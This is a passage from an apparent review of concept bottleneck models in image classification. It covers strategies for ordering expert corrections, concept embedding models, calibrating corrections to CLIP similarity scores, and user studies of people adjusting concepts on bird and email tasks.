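The simulated bird expert makes no mistakes and uses labels that depend only on the species. Each correction therefore copies an entry from the right species' row in the attribute table, and after enough corrections the classifier only has to recognise the row. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that correcting every concept reduced the bird error to 0%. On SkinCon, a collection of skin disease images annotated by medical experts, the error after the same corrections was still about 29%. A likely reason is that the skin concepts omit things that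 matter for the diagnosis. When Shin and colleagues hid half of the relevant concepts in artificial data, the error after all corrections was still about 13%.

### Which concepts to correct first

An expert's time is limited, so the order of corrections matters. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing it. One starts with the scores closest to 0.5, where the concept predictor is least certain. For a concept with predicted probability p, the priority is

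1 / |p − 0.5|

Another rule estimates how much a correction would change the answer. If y is the current set of class probabilities, and y₀ and y₁ are the probabilities after setting the concept to 0 or 1, the priority is

(1 − p) KL(y₀ ‖ y) + p KL(y₁ ‖ y)

The two rules can disagree completely. The table applies them to the zebra photograph from the introduction, with a softmax turning the class totals into probabilities:

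| Concept | Predicted score | Priority by uncertainty | Priority by expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| Hooves | 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.06 |
| Mane | 0.7 | 5.0 | 0.02 |

The score for the mane is the least certain, but the answer stays zebra even if the mane is absent. Setting the score for stripes to 0 changes the answer to horse, even though that score looks fairly certain.

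On birds, the simple uncertainty rule halved the error with 12 corrections, whereas a random order needed 43. The advantage was smaller when concepts were corrected in groups, where the rule needed 7 of the 28 groups and a random order needed 11. The expected-change rule did best on SkinCon, where the order mattered less. It requires 2k + 2 runs of the label classifier for k concepts, or 226 for the birds, but these take little time compared with an expert's work. Shin and colleagues also found that sharing a budget of corrections across a batch of images was more effective than giving every image the same number.

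### True observations that make the answer worse

Suppose that a bird's wings are hidden and a user sets "black wings" to 0 because she can't see them. In the model, 0 means that the wings are not black. Shin and colleagues tested the common practice of setting hidden concepts to 0 on photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. The error rose to more than seven times its starting value. An interface for corrections therefore needs a "not visible" option that leaves the model's score for the concept unchanged.

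The species-level labels cause a different problem. Most black terns in the bird data have black underparts, but some have white ones. The majority vote labels them all as having black underparts, and the classifier learns to associate the species with that colour. If a user correctly changes the score to white for one of the unusual birds, the change can make a correct prediction wrong. Shin and colleagues warn that the same thing could happen to people in a minority if a model used sensitive concepts such as race.

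Leakage can also cause a true observation to produce a wrong prediction. In the earlier knee example, a leaky model scores "bone spur" 0.7 for grade 2 and 0.9 for grade 3. If a radiologist confirms the spur in a grade 2 knee and sets the score to 1, the model predicts grade 3. Something similar may have happened on SkinCon, where corrections increased the average error of the sequential and joint models regardless of the rule used to choose which concepts to correct. Shin and colleagues suggest leakage and the limited set of concepts as possible reasons.

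### Concept embedding models

One score per concept leaves little room for information, which can lower accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each concept a vector while trying to keep it correctable. From the image, their model computes a vector c⁺ for the case that the concept is present, a vector c⁻ for the case that it is absent, and a probability p that it is present. The label classifier receives the mixture

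p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

If the model gives "white wings" a probability p of 0.1 but an expert knows that the wings are white, she can set p to 1. The model then uses c⁺ instead of the mixture. During training, each probability has a one-in-four chance of being replaced by the human label, which prepares the classifier for these corrections.

The method was tested on celebrity faces with only six concepts for 256 classes, where an ordinary bottleneck loses a lot of information. Before correction, it was about five points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. It also outperformed ordinary bottlenecks when many concepts were corrected. Another design, which adds unlabelled units beside the concept scores, was also accurate but hardly responded to corrections, because the added units still influenced the prediction.

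A concept embedding model also loses little accuracy when a few corrections are wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues count this as an advantage because experts make mistakes. They suggest that even the wrong vector carries useful information about the class.

That explanation points to a weakness: both vectors come from the image, so they can differ between two images with the same concept. The vector for "stripes present" might be (1, 0.4) for a zebra and (1, −0.4) for a tiger. A user sees "stripes: present" in both cases, but the classifier can use the second number to tell the animals apart, and no correction removes that information. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) accordingly treats a weak response to corrections as a sign that a model bypasses its concepts. When every concept was set to the wrong value, the concept embedding model lost less accuracy than the paper's proposed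 alternative. This tolerance helps a user who occasionally clicks the wrong box, but it makes the model unreliable for judging whether the stripes affected the prediction.

### How large a correction to a CLIP score should be

When concepts have human labels, a person correcting one knows what value to set, usually 0 or 1, but CLIP's cosine similarities have no agreed value for "present". The average similarities for visible and hidden object parts on ImageNet, described earlier, differ by less than 0.002, so moving a score from one average to the other would change almost nothing.

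Suppose that a classifier was trained on CLIP scores for "stripes" between 0.18 and 0.26, and that each extra 0.01 adds 0.5 to zebra's lead over horse. A zebra photograph scores 0.20, and horse is ahead by 1. Raising the score to 0.21 leaves horse ahead, while raising it to 0.26 puts zebra ahead by 2. Raising it to 1 would put zebra ahead by 39, which no other evidence could outweigh. In each case the user has observed only that the animal has stripes, so the prediction depends on the number that someone else chooses to represent that observation.

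For MM-CBM, Shi and colleagues add a fixed positive amount to the score of every concept labelled as present in an image, rescale the scores and classify the image again. They also run a control that most simulations lack, which raises the same number of scores per image but shuffles which label goes with which concept. If accuracy improved as much with the shuffled labels, the gain would not depend on the concept names.

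They also correct the classification of a picture that the model had labeled a barbershop because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture shows no such sign. They set that concept's weight for the class "barbershop" to zero, which avoids having to choose a new score for the image. But if a developer kept the change, the model would also ignore the sign in photographs of real barbershops.

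Some faults affect many images at once, such as the reliance on water and land backgrounds that Sammani and colleagues suspect in their converted classifiers. A user can set words such as "lake" or "forest" to zero in every photograph, but other words may still carry the same information. For example, switching off gender-related concepts barely reduced the bias in Tong and colleagues' model.

Z-CBM lets users add a phrase without choosing its weight. To simulate this, Yamaguchi and colleagues added true bird attributes to the phrases the model had selected, then ran the regression again without its sparsity penalty. Accuracy had fallen when phrases were deleted, but it rose as more attributes were added, both in random order and with the expected-change rule from Shin and colleagues.

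The new regression still tries to rebuild the same image embedding, which limits what a user can correct. If there are enough phrases to rebuild it exactly, the model gives the same answer as CLIP. Adding "red breast" can fix an error caused by phrases that described the embedding badly, but it can do little if the embedding doesn't capture the red breast. False attributes might also raise accuracy, since any additional phrase can help rebuild the embedding. Adding the same number of false attributes would show how much of the gain depends on what the phrases mean.

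*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports larger gains from a model that classifies an image by a written caption. For images from the 20 classes with the most errors, adding the correct class's top-ranked concept to the caption raises accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers. But choosing that concept requires knowing the correct class, and the concept may describe the class without being visible in the image. The result therefore shows that the classifier responds to the added words, but it doesn't show that a user who doesn't know the flower could find them.

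### What people do with the concepts

Bogani and colleagues ran two online studies with 705 participants. In the first, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the concepts included time pressure and a request for a reply. In the second, 342 people distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows, and the concepts included a striped chest. Participants received no help, the model's answer, its answer with six concepts, or its answer with concepts they could switch on and off to see whether the answer changed.

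Each person classified ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The table gives the participants' accuracy:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of support helped on emails, with no reliable difference between them. On sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were reliably better than no support, and neither was reliably better than showing only the model's answer. Someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 80%, so people who could adjust the concepts did only slightly better than the model alone.

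Seeing concepts seemed to help some people reject the model's wrong answers. When the model misclassified an email, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer.

About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises this group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, which is just significantly above the 79% for the group shown only the answer (p = 0.049). Those who did change concepts may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because excluding inactive users did not improve accuracy on emails by a comparable amount. Still, this analysis removes the least active people from one group but not the other, so it is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

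Participants were fairly good at finding errors. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that disagreed with the annotations and 5% of those that agreed. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. At these rates, if one of a sparrow's six concepts is wrong, participants would make about 0.33 repairs per photograph and change about 0.25 concepts that were already right. Not all changes to correct concepts were mistakes, because the instructions invited people to try other values.

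The difference between the two tasks may arise because the sparrow concepts are clearer than the email concepts. Two of the researchers labelled the test items themselves, and they agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts and 74% of the email concepts. If they disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone", a user correcting that concept has no clear right answer to give.

Being able to correct the model didn't increase participants' overall trust in it, which was similar with every kind of support. Participants who changed concepts were less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice.

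The sparrow study tested concept bottleneck models under favourable conditions. It used only two classes and six concepts, and the researchers chose photographs that clearly showed every concept and checked the labels by hand. They also excluded 38% of recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and many of those excluded were in the group without support. They assigned the last 151 recruits to fill the smaller groups instead of at random, though the results were the same without these recruits.

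The sparrow model also offers some evidence about new classes. Its concept predictor was trained on labelled photographs of the 198 species in the bird data other than the two sparrows. The label classifier learned from only 51 sparrow photographs, and the complete model classified 81.4% of test images correctly, compared with about half for guessing. A concept predictor can therefore be useful for species missing from its training data, at least when the choice is between two species and researchers pick six suitable concepts.

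In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied lay people and experts. The dermatology experts used about half of their interventions to correct errors and the rest to adjust concepts in other ways. They intervened less over time and reported giving little weight to the model's predictions. Furby and colleagues think participants used the changes to learn how the model behaves, which may be useful even when it doesn't improve the decision.

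According to Bogani and colleagues, the lay study gave some evidence that interaction improves decisions, especially with a less accurate model. But it had only 13 people per condition and used the card game blackjack. Neither study included people working without the model, so we can't tell from them whether people make better decisions with it than without it.

These results don't transfer directly to concepts scored by CLIP, because the sparrow model learned to detect its six concepts from human labels, although it used CLIP's image embeddings. Bogani and colleagues cite the SpLiCE paper among studies in which people judged concept explanations adequate or informative, and note that most such studies didn't measure how good people's decisions were. Users would probably have much more to correct with CLIP's scores. When the sparrow model's answer was right, at most two of its six concepts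 were wrong, but in the CLIP-scored bird classifiers that Panousis and Marcos compared, most of the selected concepts were wrong.
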